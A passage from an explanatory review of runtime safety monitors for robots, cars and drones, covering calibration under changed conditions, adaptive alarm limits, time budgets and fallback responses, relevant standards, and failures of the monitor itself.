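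One remedy is to include the expected changes in the calibration data. *SAFECAST* (2026) does this for robot controllers that follow written instructions, by adding runs with deliberately altered images, instructions or surroundings. The added runs improved failure detection under changed conditions, including on a real robot, but they do not restore the formal guarantee and may not help with changes the researchers did not anticipate.

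Engineers can also leave a margin for a limited change in conditions, as in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025). Suppose the new conditions make no outcome more than two percentage points more likely than before. To keep false alarms below 5%, engineers can calibrate for 3% by using the 97th of 99 scores instead of the 95th. If the change could be as large as five percentage points, no limit would be high enough. This approach is limited because engineers have to know the size of the change in advance.

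A monitor can also adjust its own limit as it runs. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common method that raises the limit after every alarm and lowers it slightly after every quiet reading. If q is the limit, the update is

new q = q + η(e − α)

where e is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and η sets how fast the limit adapts. With η = 0.1 m and α = 1%, an alarm raises the limit by 0.099 m and a quiet reading lowers it by 0.001 m. In the long run, these steps balance only if 1% of readings cause an alarm, so the method keeps the alarm rate at its target even when conditions change.

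However, the limit also adapts to faults. If a sensor suddenly starts reading 1 m too high, the limit rises by 1 m after about 1/0.1 = 10 extra alarms, and the alarm rate then returns to 1%. A slow drift is even harder to notice. If the error grows by 0.1 mm per reading, the alarm rate rises by 0.0001/0.1, from 1% to 1.1%, and stays there however large the error becomes. At ten readings a second, the error reaches 3.6 m after an hour.

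Atarmla also proves a limit on what any monitor can detect from a single signal. Suppose a monitor must not raise alarms about harmless drift of up to 1 mm/s in either direction. If a fault adds a drift of +2 mm/s while the harmless drift is −1 mm/s, the total is +1 mm/s, which no analysis of these readings can distinguish from harmless drift. The proof is convincing, but it doesn't cover a monitor that can compare this signal with a second sensor.

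### The time budget

An alarm is useful only if the system can detect the problem, decide what to do and complete the fallback before harm occurs. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s and its sensors can first detect a stationary obstacle at 60 m. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 33 m, which leaves about 27 m, or 1.3 seconds, for everything that happens before the brakes act.

| Step | Time with three alarms in a row | Time with ten alarms in a row |
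|---|---|---|
| Processing the sensor data | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Waiting for further alarms at ten readings a second | 0.2 s | 0.9 s |
| Deciding on the response | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Brakes starting to act | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Total | 0.85 s | 1.55 s |

With three alarms in a row, the car stops with almost 10 m to spare. With ten, it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s (26 km/h), although the monitor detected it correctly.

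The slowest step after an alarm may be waiting for a person to respond. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 100 m in that time.

Yu and colleagues note that a driving model's successive plans overlap by several seconds, so a slow monitor may need to check only some of them. Checking fewer plans reduces the computing power needed but doesn't make each check faster.

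### Choosing a response

The best response depends on how much time is left, how certain the alarm is and what the machine can still do safely.

| Response | When it is suitable | Possible harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Warn a person | There is plenty of time | The person learns to ignore alarms |
| Ignore a sensor | Other sensors can replace it | The machine loses a source that was right |
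| Slow down | Danger falls with speed | Delay, or an obstruction to traffic |
| Stop | The machine is stable and in a safe place | A car behind hits it, or a robot falls |
| Hand over to a person | The person is alert and informed | The person takes over unprepared |
| Switch to a simpler controller | It does not need the faulty part | The machine loses abilities it needs |

A needless response to an alarm can do serious harm, as when the Hakuto-R lunar lander ignored its working laser rangefinder. The opposite mistake is to delay a response because false alarms are common, as Uber did when it held back its test car's braking for one second.

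Stopping is the usual default, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, argues that no response is safe in every situation. A robot that stops immediately while balancing, carrying a load or touching a person can cause an injury. It may first have to put the load down or move to a stable position.

Switching to a simpler controller is difficult when the fault is in perception. Ferreira and colleagues note that a simple controller for a car or drone often needs a neural network to know where obstacles are. Designers therefore tend to resort to emergency braking or a human driver, although braking can be dangerous on a motorway and a driver may react too slowly. For some faults, the machine can repair its input instead, for example by removing haze from an image or using a backup sensor.

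Responses can also be graded. Crossing a low limit could make the car slow down, and crossing a higher one could make it brake hard. Slowing from 20 to 10 m/s reduces the stopping distance on a dry road from 43 m to about 13 m, and if the alarm is false, the car has lost only a little time.

RiskMonitor's developers tested it in simulated hazardous scenes, where an alarm made the car brake to a standstill. The driving system crashed in 64% of runs without the monitor and in 24% with it. Crashes with stationary objects fell from 37% to 0.6%, but head-on crashes fell only from 85% to 56%. In a head-on encounter, a stopped car may still be in the other vehicle's path, so steering away might work better.

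This is good evidence that the alarms often come early enough to be useful, but it doesn't show whether automatic braking would make ordinary driving safer. Every scene was hazardous, so the crash rates don't include the harm from needless braking. The researchers also chose the limit that gave the largest difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. This method doesn't account for how rare danger is, so most alarms on an ordinary road could be false.

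### Standards for aircraft and cars

Aviation rules already take some of these consequences into account. Schirmer and colleagues describe SORA, a method for assessing the risk of drone operations. A drone that fails and falls once every thousand hours is unsafe, but flying it may be acceptable where nobody lives. The requirements become stricter as the number of people below and the amount of air traffic increase. A monitor can help an operator stay within the approved conditions by checking the drone's location, the weather and the quality of its data link.

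Schirmer and colleagues describe guidance from EASA, the European regulator, on machine learning in aircraft. Part of it addresses risks that remain after testing, and involves monitoring both the inputs and the outputs of the learned component. SAE International's guidelines for developing civil aircraft require engineers to trace each requirement to the functions that fulfil it and the tests that verify it. Schirmer and colleagues found that these documents, like ASTM's F3269, don't specify how to build a monitor.

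For cars, Ferreira and colleagues cite two international standards, ISO 26262 and a draft of ISO 21448. These break risk down into exposure (how often a situation arises), severity (how bad the harm would be) and controllability (whether people can still prevent it). The same factors apply to false alarms. Needless hard braking is a minor problem on an empty road, but much more dangerous with a lorry close behind.

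### If the monitor itself fails

A monitor can fail because its rule is wrong, its code doesn't match the rule, or its hardware breaks. Tools such as RTLola generate the code from formal rules, which makes a mismatch less likely and lets engineers calculate in advance how much memory the monitor will need.

However, Schirmer and colleagues point out that some rules have no fixed memory limit. To find the exact median over a time window, a monitor must store every reading in the window. A rule that starts a new timer for every waypoint also has no fixed limit unless engineers restrict the number of waypoints.

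Hardware can still break after the code has passed every test, and a broken monitor is as silent as one that finds nothing wrong. Suppose a monitor breaks once every 10,000 hours on average and engineers test it every 100 hours by injecting a fault. A breakdown then goes unnoticed for about 50 hours on average, so the monitor is out of action 0.5% of the time. Testing it only every 2,000 hours raises this to about 10%. If the monitor also misses 5% of faults when it works, breakdowns would then cause more missed faults than detection errors do.

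A faster safeguard is to have the monitor send an "all clear" signal in every control cycle. If the signal doesn't arrive, the machine switches to its fallback. A monitor failure therefore triggers a false alarm instead of going unnoticed, so the fallback has to be safe enough to use when nothing else is wrong.

A monitor can also fail along with the system it observes if they share a power supply, clock or sensor data. RiskMonitor, for example, gets its information about other road users from the driving system. In 11% to 21% of the dangerous plans, the driving system had not detected the object in its path. With the alarm limit set to flag 10% of the safe plans, an earlier version of RiskMonitor caught fewer of these dangerous plans than of those where the driving system had detected the object.
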